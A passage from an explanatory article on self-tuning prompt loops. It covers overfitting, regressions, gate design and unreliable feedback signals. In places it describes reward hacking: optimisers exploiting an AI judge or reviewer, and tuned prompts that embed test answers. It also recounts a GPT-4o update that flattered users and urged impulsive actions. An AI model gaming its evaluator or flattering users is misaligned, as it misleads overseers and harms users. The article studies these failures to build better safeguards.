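4. The optimiser never sees a fixed share of the test cases.
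5. Each test set includes a canary, a case with a deliberately wrong reference answer. An honest agent will fail it, so a perfect score sets off an audit.

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a model can't tell from the wording of an edit how it will behave. The total is less impressive than it looks, because two rejections happened when the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the code did, and a third is the placeholder incident, which a person caught, according to the same paper.

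The checks also depend on the judge more than the word "deterministic" suggests. For the contract tests with free-form answers, R comes from a language model's marks. An edit that adds words the judge tends to reward could pass the format check, stay within the edit limit and raise R. It would probably also raise the score on the hidden cases, because the same judge marks them. Wahi lists two unsolved judge errors, which are ranking trivial faults above serious ones and failing correct answers that use different words.

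The optimiser can exploit the Teacher in a similar way. When the Teacher rejects an edit, the optimiser sees its objections and gets up to three attempts. Wahi points out that an edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit the Teacher better.

### Weights, selection and prompts

In the later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares three ways a flawed score can change a system. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments on language models.

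| | Training the weights | Selecting among outputs | Rewriting a persistent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's numbers | Which draft the customer receives | The text that precedes every conversation |
| Where an exploit persists | In the model | In the scoring rule | In a text file |
| Usual limit | A penalty for moving far from the original behaviour | The number of drafts | The number or length of edits |
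| What a person can inspect | Numbers that are hard to interpret | The drafts and the choice | The exact wording |

Selection can only return something that the model would already write, however rarely. It is also limited in how far it can shift the output. When the system picks the best of *n* drafts, the KL divergence (the usual measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the selected output and the model's ordinary output is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

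Prompt edits have no comparable ceiling. A rule that allows two edits a week limits how often the prompt changes, but not how much the behaviour changes. Short remarks about honey and dolphins ruined GPT-5 mini's maths score. One edit may also replace a long block of text, and a year of weekly edits can add up to a great deal.

Limiting how far the system's behaviour can shift wouldn't be enough either if the measure is wrong about behaviour close to what the system already does. Wahi adds a simple stand-in for prompt editing to the five-reply example, and it can shift the model's habits only to a limited extent. When the measure overrates reply a, the score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The model already wrote that reply half the time, so a modest shift was enough to cause the drop.

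Prompts are unusual in that one accepted exploit affects every later conversation, yet anyone can read the prompt, compare it with last week's version and remove the exploit in seconds. Test cases and expected answers can also end up in a prompt almost word for word, which is easy to find if someone looks. However, readers cannot tell a prompt's effect from its wording, and a later section covers how well they spot reward hacking in a prompt.

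Companies often combine the three. Suppose the shop's new prompt makes empty reassurance more common, and the judge picks the most reassuring of four drafts. If the shop trained a cheaper model on the chosen replies a year later, restoring the old prompt would not remove the tendency from that model's weights.

### Ratings from users

The shop could avoid the judge's habits by relying on customer ratings, but these are a flawed measure too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update changed the model's weights, which a self-tuning loop does not do, but it involved the kind of feedback that a prompt loop might use.

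In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users liked it. The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because it too counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and user preferences, which favour a flattering model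 if users enjoy flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The shop's ratings also come too early. A customer who hears on Wednesday that the sofa will definitely arrive on Friday gives five stars that day. If the sofa doesn't arrive, the complaint on Saturday goes to a different department, so a loop that tunes on the stars would keep a prompt that produces confident promises.

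Anyone who can tamper with the feedback can also steer the optimiser, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

### Decisions from recruiters

Metaview sells AI software for hiring. It uses recruiters' decisions, which might seem a safer measure than stars, to adjust a text that works much like a prompt. Its Application Review product drafts an Ideal Candidate Profile in plain language from the job advert, and the recruiter edits and approves it. A model then compares every application with the profile, assigns it a category from strong to low match, and gives its reasons. Recruiters mark applicants yes, maybe or no, and the profile changes in response.

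Anthropic's *Evaluation systems that learn from every decision* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by Metaview's Nick Mayhew, explains that the system finds its criteria in people's decisions because defining a good candidate in advance rarely works.

Metaview's pages differ on how automatic the process is. Metaview calls the profile "self-learning" and says it updates as recruiters accept and reject people, but on the same page it says the system suggests refinements. According to the documentation, the recruiter chooses when to refine the profile. The software never rejects an applicant by itself, and recruiters can restore an earlier version of the profile.

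The recruiter can see the model's category and reasons before deciding, so the recruiter's decision is not an independent check on the profile. Some of the agreement between the recruiter and the model may come from the recruiter following the model's rating.

People at the bottom of the list may get no decision at all, which is a bigger gap. Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter reads the 40 best matches. The profile undervalues career changers, so ten good ones are among the other 160. The profile then adjusts to the recruiter's decisions on the top 40, which provide no evidence that it was wrong about career changers. Similarly, a router that stops sending questions to an underrated model gets no new evidence that the model is better than its rating.

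Metaview calls this "rejection by ranking" and says its product can't prevent it. It advises recruiters to read a sample from the low end of the ranking, notice where they keep overriding the model, and check whether the people who advance are skewed against any group. It also warns that consistent use of biased criteria "just makes the bias efficient". Even a recruiter who follows this advice is recording who looked promising on paper, and how well those people do the job can't be measured until months later.

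### Standards that change with reading

All these measures assume that people know what they want before the loop starts. But Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, point to research showing that people's criteria shift as they review a model's outputs, a problem called criteria drift. People's standards change while the judge stays the same, unlike in a loop that rewrites its own judge.

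The shop's manager might start with the criterion "polite and accurate". After reading a hundred conversations, she notices that the assistant answers delivery questions correctly but never mentions that the customer will need two people to carry the sofa upstairs. She had no criterion for this because she hadn't thought of it. An optimiser could have spent a month raising the "polite and accurate" score without fixing the omission. Husain and Shankar argue that automatic optimisation can fix known failures but can't discover new ones. They advise developers to read traces and take open-ended notes first, and to leave the optimiser for the final improvements, once the tests are good.

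Recruiters' standards also change. Metaview recommends its product for cases where priorities change after the first interviews, and the product re-evaluates applicants whenever the profile changes. Recruiters' earlier decisions still reflect the old priorities, so a system that learns from decisions made both before and after the change would average two standards.

Whenever the shop updates its criteria, it has to mark the incumbent again before the gate compares it with a new candidate. For example, the incumbent's score might fall from 41 out of 50 to 33 once the judge also looks for the point about carrying the sofa. A new candidate that scores 38 on the updated criteria would then be better than the incumbent, but the gate would reject it if it still used the old score of 41.

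## Overfitting to the test cases

A loop can overfit even if its quality measure is sound. Suppose the furniture shop had a scorer that marked every answer exactly as the shop would. A tuned prompt could still do better on the shop's saved questions than with customers, because the saved questions are only a sample. The loop may have picked a candidate that scored well on that sample by chance, or written rules that work for few other questions.

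### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose the optimiser writes 20 candidates, and each would answer exactly 80% of all possible customer questions correctly. The shop tests each one on 100 questions, and chance affects each score independently. The standard deviation of a score is then

`√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04`

or 4 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate scores about 87.5%. With customers it will get 80%, like the other 19.

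Choosing among equally accurate candidates does no harm in itself. But suppose the 20 candidates each have a true accuracy of 80%, while the incumbent has a true accuracy of 82% and scores 82% on the test. At least one candidate will almost certainly score higher, and the gate will then install a prompt that is two points less accurate.

A longer test shrinks the false gain:

| Questions | Standard deviation | Average score of the best of 20 |
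|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 90.6% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 87.5% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 83.7% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 81.9% |

Halving the false gain takes four times as many questions. Extra candidates raise it more slowly.

The false gain is also smaller when candidates tend to get the same questions right. Two candidates with 80% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on about 68 of the 100 questions. If the figure is instead 92, because the candidates differ by only a sentence or two, their scores have a correlation of 0.75. This halves the false gain, as quadrupling the number of questions would, and the best of the 20 scores 83.7% on average.

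*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers made such similar predictions that a reused test set stayed reliable for longer. Different prompts for the same language model probably produce similar answers too. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned the prompts of three AI judges that check claims against evidence, and 49 of the 120 held-out cases were judged wrongly under every version. Completely rewriting a prompt probably changes more answers than editing one sentence, so it would leave more room for the score to improve by luck.

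### Gains that shrink on new cases

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured how much of the gain from prompt tuning carries over to new tasks. They used GEPA to tune an agent that writes research reports with citations. GEPA chose among candidate prompts using a validation set of 24 tasks. They then ran the first and best prompts on 500 held-out tasks, which shared no topics with the tuning tasks.

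The average score rose by 0.202 on the validation set and by 0.079 on the held-out tasks (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The held-out gain was real, but the validation set alone would have overstated it by a factor of 2.6. In two more runs, the validation gains were 0.290 and 0.147, and the corresponding held-out gains were 0.130 and 0.112.

Luck in a small sample could account for much of the gap. Scores varied widely between tasks, so the difference between two prompts on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The winning prompt was also chosen as the best of six rewrites. Its validation score was 0.093 higher than its held-out score, while the starting prompt's was 0.030 lower, and both differences inflated the apparent gain.

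Other experiments found smaller gaps. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases. Of the 12 that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test and three each scored one question lower.

Wahi reports an even closer match. In the largest of the prompt-tuning loops, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. One more correct answer would have made the gain 15.8 points, and one fewer would have made it 5.3. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few to detect much except a collapse in performance.

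*MAGE* (2026) reports such a collapse after GEPA tuned prompts on 30 examples. The optimised prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. Luck in choosing among equal candidates can explain why a gain disappears, but not a loss of 28 points, so the new prompts must have contained something that made the model worse at questions outside those 30 examples.

### Wearing out a validation set

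The calculation with 20 candidates assumed that the optimiser wrote them all before seeing any scores. In a loop, each round's results influence the next round's candidates, so the search gradually adapts to the quirks of the validation set. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger on data with no pattern. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. (Their "holdout" helps to choose the result, so it works like the shop's validation set.) A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed related to the label in the training data, kept those that were related to it in the same direction in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier.

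No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. Each attribute leaned slightly towards one label by chance, and the check against the holdout kept the attributes that leaned the same way in both sets. Together, 500 of these slight leanings produced the high score, even with 10,000 cases.

The shop's loop could do something similar by accepting one small edit after another because each happens to help with the same 50 questions.

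Dwork and colleagues also explain how quickly reuse can make a test set unreliable. Suppose the optimiser is told only whether the gate accepted each candidate. After 20 rounds there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of yes and no, and each could lead to a different next candidate. If any candidate fixed in advance has a probability β of passing by luck, the candidate the search reaches could have a probability of up to about a million times β. If the gate accepted at most three candidates in those rounds, there are only 1,351 possible sequences, so the limit falls to 1,351 times β. An optimiser that receives exact scores gets more information each round, and one that reads the test questions gets more still.

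Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the software compares its average score on the training set with its average on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, the software returns only the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns a noisy version of the holdout score and deducts one from a fixed budget.
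4. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%. In theory it can handle an enormous number of queries to the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But by the formula in the paper, it needs at least 3,000 cases to keep the holdout score within 4 points of the true score with 95% confidence, and the shop has 50.

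*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test much closer to the shop's situation. A loop edited an agent's memory and its rules for selecting evidence, using the same 20 questions to propose each change and to decide whether to keep it. Over five runs, the average gain on those 20 questions reached 24.44 points, but the gain on 100 test questions was smaller.

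However, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) points out that people who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than the theoretical worst case. It still proposes a stricter gate based on counting the possible sequences of decisions. A later section covers such gates.

### Longer prompts and narrower rules

*RRSI* (2026) lists other ways to overfit besides luck. A loop can write patterns from the benchmark into the system, or keep adding complexity that helps only on the tuning cases.

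The winning prompt in Lumer and colleagues' experiment contained a list of training questions with their answers, which took up 52% of one of the agent's two system prompts and 39% of the other. The list can't explain the inflated validation gain, because the validation tasks covered different topics. It didn't seem to help even on the listed questions, where the new prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on held-out tasks. General rules, such as giving each claim its own citation, probably produced the gain.

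Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study a related problem, in which a tuned prompt works on one kind of question and fails on a slightly different kind. They measure it with a gap:

`gap = error rate on the new kind of question − error rate on the training cases`

A prompt shows "distributional overfitting" when optimisation lowers its error on the training cases and widens the gap between that error and its error on new questions. This definition includes some prompts that improve on both. For example, if errors fall by 10 points on the training cases and by 5 on the new questions, the gap widens.

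Fu and colleagues blame prompts that grow longer while their rules grow narrower. One of their examples of a broad rule is to list each item before counting, and one of a narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

`length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)`

where a rule's scope runs from 0 to 1, according to how relevant it is across the questions the prompt might face. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 would have an inefficiency of 20, and a 600-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 would have 300. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg never calculates this number. It counts tokens and asks a language model whether the rules have become narrower.

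TextReg builds on TextGrad's written criticism and adds three stages:

1. A model sorts each criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style, and discards the last two. A running list of earlier rules helps, because a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, the software checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether it has become narrower. Either result produces an instruction to shorten or generalise.
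3. The optimiser combines this instruction with the criticism of the task. If the two conflict, fixing the task comes first.

The researchers tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on similar puzzles with more. This table shows the results on seven-object puzzles, averaged over two types of puzzle and two small models:

| Round | TextGrad, tokens | TextGrad, accuracy | TextReg, tokens | TextReg, accuracy |
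|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 42.0% | 41 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 43.0% | 135 | 47.5% |
| 6 | 264 | 42.3% | 139 | 48.6% |
| 9 | 289 | 43.2% | 152 | 48.1% |
| 12 | 351 | 39.8% | 160 | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompt grew to more than eight times its original length and performed slightly worse than the starting prompt. Length isn't the whole explanation, because another optimiser, REVOLVE, finished with a prompt of only 131 tokens and 43.9% accuracy.

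Across four small models and puzzles with five and seven objects, TextReg averaged 60.2% and TextGrad 53.3%. A fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning also averaged 53.3%, so twelve rounds of TextGrad produced no average gain on the harder puzzles.

Some of TextReg's advantage comes from making about twice as many calls as TextGrad to the model that writes criticism and edits. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number of calls, its average rose to 57.9%, which cut TextReg's lead from 7.0 points to 2.3. TextReg also did about two points worse than TextGrad on new three-object puzzles.

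The shop could not detect this kind of overfitting by testing the prompt on held-out questions from the same week. A prompt tuned on June's questions might do well on other questions from June, then fail in December when customers ask about gift wrapping and holiday deliveries.

### Why short prompts may generalise

There is also a theoretical argument that prompts should overfit less than their flexibility suggests. Most possible strings of words are nonsense that no optimiser would write. A search that only considers short, natural instructions has fewer ways to match the quirks of a small sample.

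A generalisation bound turns this argument into a number, an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with a chosen probability. Before looking at the test cases, someone uses a language model to assign a probability to every possible prompt. This is the prior. For a loop that ends with one prompt, a standard version of the bound is approximately

`true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m )`

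where P is the prior probability of the chosen prompt, m is the number of test cases, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The more surprising the prompt, the larger the margin on the right.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a related formula to detecting hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. They used ProTeGi to search for the prompt with the lowest bound on its error, with a prior based on a short description of the task. The search found "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. The bound is true but weak, since guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error of about 50%. They call the result a promising step because such bounds often exceed 100%, which makes them uninformative.

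Searching for accuracy alone produced a longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was lower on the training cases (8.7%, compared with 13.1%) but higher on the test cases (14.1%). This is consistent with overfitting, although the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap. Madras and colleagues also describe earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues (2023), whose bounds were often within a few points of the true error but used thousands of examples.

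The bound suits a self-tuning loop because it can cover every possible prompt at once, however many rounds the search took and however often it reused the test cases. But the margin depends heavily on the number of cases and the length of the prompt. For "Is this hate speech?", ln(1/P) was 17.4. With δ at 5%, the formula above would add 49 percentage points to the measured error on 50 cases and 12 on 1,000. If TextGrad's 351-token prompt added an average of 2 per token to ln(1/P), the margin on 1,000 cases would be about 60 percentage points.

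The bounds also rest on assumptions that a long-running loop tends to break. The test cases must be independent random draws from the same population as future inputs. The shop breaks this rule if it builds its test from low-scoring conversations or keeps using June's questions in December. The prior must not depend on the cases that measure the error. If the shop based each month's prior on the current prompt, which it had tuned on the same 50 questions, the bound would no longer hold. Madras and colleagues allow for a prior learned from data, but they set aside part of the sample to learn it and count only the rest in the bound.

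The model must also stay the same. The shop could meet these conditions for a while with a short prompt and a random sample of recent conversations, but it would need a new sample whenever its customers' questions or the model changed.

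## Fixes that break other behaviour

An edit can fix one behaviour and break another. Suppose the furniture shop's optimiser adds the sentence "Always look up the order before giving a delivery date", and the assistant stops inventing dates. Then someone who hasn't bought anything asks how long a sofa usually takes to arrive. The assistant used to answer "two to three weeks", but now it asks for an order number that doesn't exist. This is a regression, something the system did correctly before a change and does wrongly after it.

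Regressions are common in these systems because the model reads the whole prompt for every request. In ordinary software, a programmer can often repair the refund function without touching the delivery function, but a sentence added to a prompt to fix refunds can also change how the model handles deliveries. Changes to tools, memory and workflow steps can have similar side effects when many kinds of request share them.

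Optimisers are poor at predicting which tasks their edits will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the optimiser listed which of 89 coding tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. It named 51.4% of the tasks that the edits fixed, but only 11.1% of those they broke. Random guessing would have found about 5% of the broken ones. Asking the optimiser whether its own edit is safe therefore adds little protection.

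### Right answers that turn wrong

The shop's gate accepted a candidate that got 44 questions right because the incumbent got 41. The candidate may have fixed three answers and broken none, or fixed nine and broken six. A gate that compares only the totals will accept it either way, and as *SAGE* (2026) points out, the broken answers can then stay broken.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts the two kinds of change separately:

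`net change = answers fixed − answers broken`

`churn = answers fixed + answers broken`

In the shop's example the net change is 3 in both cases, but the churn is 3 in one and 15 in the other. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, then compared the starting and final prompts on each test question. These are six of their nine results:

| Test | Model | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
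|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (a rule of legal evidence) | GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| AIME (competition maths) | GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| MMLU (six exam subjects) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

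In five of the nine, churn was at least five times the net change. The edit in the last row, however, fixed many answers without breaking any.

In the first hearsay result, the starting prompt's task section only told the model to decide whether a statement was hearsay. The optimiser replaced this with a six-step legal procedure, and accuracy on the validation questions rose from 76% to 96%. On the test questions, 13 answers changed, but the model got only one more right than before.

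Some answers would have changed without any edit, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When the researchers reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench questions, one answer changed, compared with ten when they used an edited prompt for the same model. A single repeat is weak evidence, but it suggests that edits caused most of the changes.

Showing the optimiser which answers it has broken might help it break fewer. The researchers tested this on the hearsay task, with five runs in which the optimiser received a list of the answers its last edit had fixed and broken, and five without the list. On average, 3.1 tuning answers changed per round with the list, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gain was about the same, and test accuracy fell by more than five points in both groups.

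Showing the optimiser every question it must not break creates another problem, because those questions become tuning questions. In a separate hearsay experiment, the starting prompt got 44 of 64 test questions right. The optimiser's new prompt got 47 right when the optimiser never saw these questions, and 61 when it received them as feedback. This was one run with an earlier version of the optimiser, so the size of the gap may not repeat. If the shop lets the optimiser read its regression questions, the score on them may be almost perfect while other answers get worse.

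### Approving rules one at a time

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a gate that checks directly for regressions. Their agent writes itself rules when something goes wrong, and a separate program decides which to keep.

1. Software scores the agent's work after each turn and flags a stall or a drop.
2. The agent reads the trace and writes a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action".
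3. With the new rule in force, the software replays up to three saved failures like the one that prompted it. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are past sessions that scored well on at least some measures.
4. The rule stays if it raises the target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failure, and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

Over 16 runs on three benchmarks, the agents wrote 2,306 rules and the software kept 1,244. Replays accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed its target but harmed behaviour that used to work, so a gate that checked only the target would have accepted it. The other 172 had not fixed their target.

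That count could be wrong in either direction. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the drops may have been chance. The software may also have missed some harm, because it checked only two protected cases and did not choose ones related to the new rule. If a rule harms one in ten of the things the agent does well, two cases picked at random have only a 19% chance of including one of them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the software couldn't replay sessions, so it watched the next three instead, with no protected cases, and rejected nothing.

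Approved rules can also do harm in combination. Tayebati and colleagues compared each agent with an unmodified copy that worked through the same tasks in the same order. One of these agents, which used GPT-5.6 Luna on the AppWorld benchmark, gradually lost its lead:

| Quarter of the run | Lead over the unmodified agent |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

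Between the first and last quarters, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text the agent read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times what the unmodified agent read. Every rule had passed its own test. Over the whole run the agent was still ahead by 0.004, so the overall average did not show the decline.

The researchers suggest that the growing number of rules may have distracted the model from the task, or that individually sensible rules may have given conflicting instructions. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. However, of the five configurations they tracked in this way, only this one had a statistically clear downward trend. Another agent on the same benchmark kept its lead while its rules grew from 10 to 47.

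The software had a second check for this problem, which replayed all the saved cases with all the active rules and looked for scores that had dropped by 0.05 or more. It could have missed the decline because it covered only saved cases, because the loss was smaller than 0.05 and spread over many tasks, or because a replay may not recreate the clutter of a live session.

It is still unclear how much the gate itself helped. Agents with the full system beat unmodified copies in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically significant. Tayebati and colleagues also did not test a version that accepted every rule immediately, which would have isolated the gate's effect. The system cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent waited for its scores after each turn.

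*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data. Before release, the software verifies each edit separately, replays the accepted edits together, and checks the combined version for regressions on questions that were not used to write the edits. The shop could do the same with a month's worth of new sentences. This would reveal conflicts among those sentences, but it would miss a slow loss that began months earlier.

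### A rule against losing any solved task

A stricter gate could reject every edit that makes even one previously solved task fail. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this rule, called the seesaw constraint.

HarnessX edits the program around a fixed model, including the prompts, tools, memory and control flow. It builds this program from small components that run at set points, such as before a model call or after a tool returns. The optimiser can therefore replace one component without rewriting the rest, but the new component may still affect behaviour elsewhere.

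In each round, a language model summarises the traces, plans which kinds of edit to try, and writes candidates. Each candidate comes with a list of the tasks it should improve and those it might harm. The model then reviews and ranks the candidates, but ordinary code makes the final decision. It runs basic software tests and rejects any candidate that fails a task the system had already solved. A task counts as solved if either of the system's two attempts succeeds.

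The rule did not prevent a large drop in score in a run on simulated telecom customer service, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to follow the company's policies. In each of five consecutive rounds, the optimiser added another reminder to the agent's instructions. The score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. When the model reviewed the sixth reminder, it noted that the previous five edits were all of the same type. It approved the edit anyway, because its forecasts had mostly been right and the system had recorded no regressions. The score then fell 14 points to 80.7%. The optimiser recovered the lost points two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a different structure.

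The researchers blame the two-attempt scoring, which hides gradual weakening. If a task succeeds with probability p on one attempt, it counts as solved with probability

`1 − (1 − p)²`

If a test counts a task as solved when at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, a drop in the success rate per attempt from 90% to 70% lowers the score only from 99% to 91%. Customers would notice the full drop, because they usually get only one attempt.

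This explains how damage could build up unseen, but it doesn't fully explain the sixth edit. The 14-point drop was in the two-attempt score itself, so whole tasks had gone from solved to failed. The check before release must have missed losses that showed up in the next full evaluation, perhaps because it covered fewer tasks or because the attempts succeeded by luck.

The same thing happened more slowly on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file reading. With GPT-5.4, the system's success rate on 103 tasks peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and fell to 49.5% by the end of round 15.

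Making the check more thorough would create the opposite problem. Suppose the system has solved 76 tasks, as it had on GAIA at its peak, and each would pass again 99% of the time. An edit that changed nothing would still lose at least one task by chance in 53% of tests, so the gate would reject more than half of harmless edits. The gate would also reject a useful edit that helps 20 tasks and harms one.

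HarnessX's remedy is to keep several versions of the system and send each task to the version that has done best on similar ones. An edit that helps some tasks and harms others creates a new version, and the gate tests each version only on the tasks it handles. On GAIA this arrangement finished at 87.4%, its highest score, and used 25% fewer tokens. That is only a tuning score, because the researchers never tested the evolved systems on new tasks. The shop could similarly keep one prompt for deliveries and another for refunds, but it would then have several prompts to maintain and would depend on a router to recognise each kind of question.

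### Ten losses of one point

Small losses can accumulate even when the gate works as designed. Suppose the shop accepts any edit that fixes a complaint unless a test shows a drop in overall accuracy, and the test can detect only drops of five points or more. If ten edits in a row each fix one rare complaint but lower accuracy elsewhere by one point, the gate can accept all ten.

| Version | Accuracy | Change from previous version | Change from original |
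|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | |
| After edit 1 | 89% | −1 | −1 |
| After edit 4 | 86% | −1 | −4 |
| After edit 5 | 85% | −1 | −5 |
| After edit 10 | 80% | −1 | −10 |

In an idealised example, each of ten edits loses one point, and the gate rejects any loss of five points or more. If the gate compares each candidate with its predecessor, it accepts all ten edits. If it compares each candidate with the original, it rejects the fifth, because losses become easier to detect against a fixed reference as they add up. Comparison with the original keeps the total loss below five points, while comparison with the predecessor only keeps each edit's loss below five and puts no limit on the total.

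Drug regulators already called this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for medical software that updates itself after approval. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and no other measure falls by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. An acceptable update to software that detects blocked brain arteries might raise fewer false alarms but miss slightly more blockages.

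Feng and colleagues compare two simple policies. One tests each update against the version now in use, which encourages improvement over time but lets the reference get worse. The other tests against the version that regulators first approved. That reference stays fixed, but the system can return to the original standard after years of progress. If the shop's assistant had improved from 80% to 92%, a five-point margin from the original would let it fall to 75%. Neither policy limits how many bad updates pass by luck over a long series of tests. In the paper's simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under policies without such a limit. A later section describes tests that control these errors.

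A loop that accepts only higher-scoring candidates can also get worse over time, because a worse candidate can score higher by chance. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a retest of every version from 16 optimisation runs on Terminal-Bench, half of which used GEPA. The loops had run each task once per version, and their scores showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When each task was attempted eight times, the real change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2.

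Comparing each version with its predecessor is safe if edits are accepted only on strong enough evidence. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that gains add up if every accepted edit has shown a real gain and the total chance of error stays within a set limit, even though each accepted version becomes the next reference. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. To meet the first condition, the shop would have to reject most small edits, because its 50 questions can't confirm a gain of one or two points.

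### The cost of a fixed original

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared evolved agents with their fixed originals. They applied four optimisation methods, including GEPA and Hyperagents, to two kinds of agent on two benchmarks, which produced 16 evolved agents. They ran each evolved agent and its original eight times on every task.

Eleven of the 16 evolved agents succeeded more often than their starting versions. The other five did worse, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, although each was the version its loop had picked as the best. Differences this small could be partly chance. All 16 solved some tasks that their starting versions hadn't and failed some that they had, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in eight attempts. One agent's success rate on banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, but it lost ten tasks while gaining 13. Some of these changes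 would also be luck, since an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts may easily fail all eight the next time.

The main drawback is the number of runs. The banking benchmark has 97 tasks, so eight attempts at each come to 776 runs per version. Eight attempts at the shop's 50 questions would take 400 runs. The shop could reuse the original's results, but then any luck in them would affect every later comparison. If it ran the original only once and got an unusually low score, the gate would be too lenient for as long as it used that score.

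Saved results also go out of date when the model, the judge or the questions change. One solution is to keep a frozen copy of the original system and run it on the same new questions as the updated one. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) does this and subtracts any change that also appears in the frozen copy. If both versions of the shop's assistant score six points lower in December, the holiday questions are probably harder, but if only the updated version does, the edits are the likely cause. The frozen copy doesn't have to answer customers, but it roughly doubles the amount of testing.

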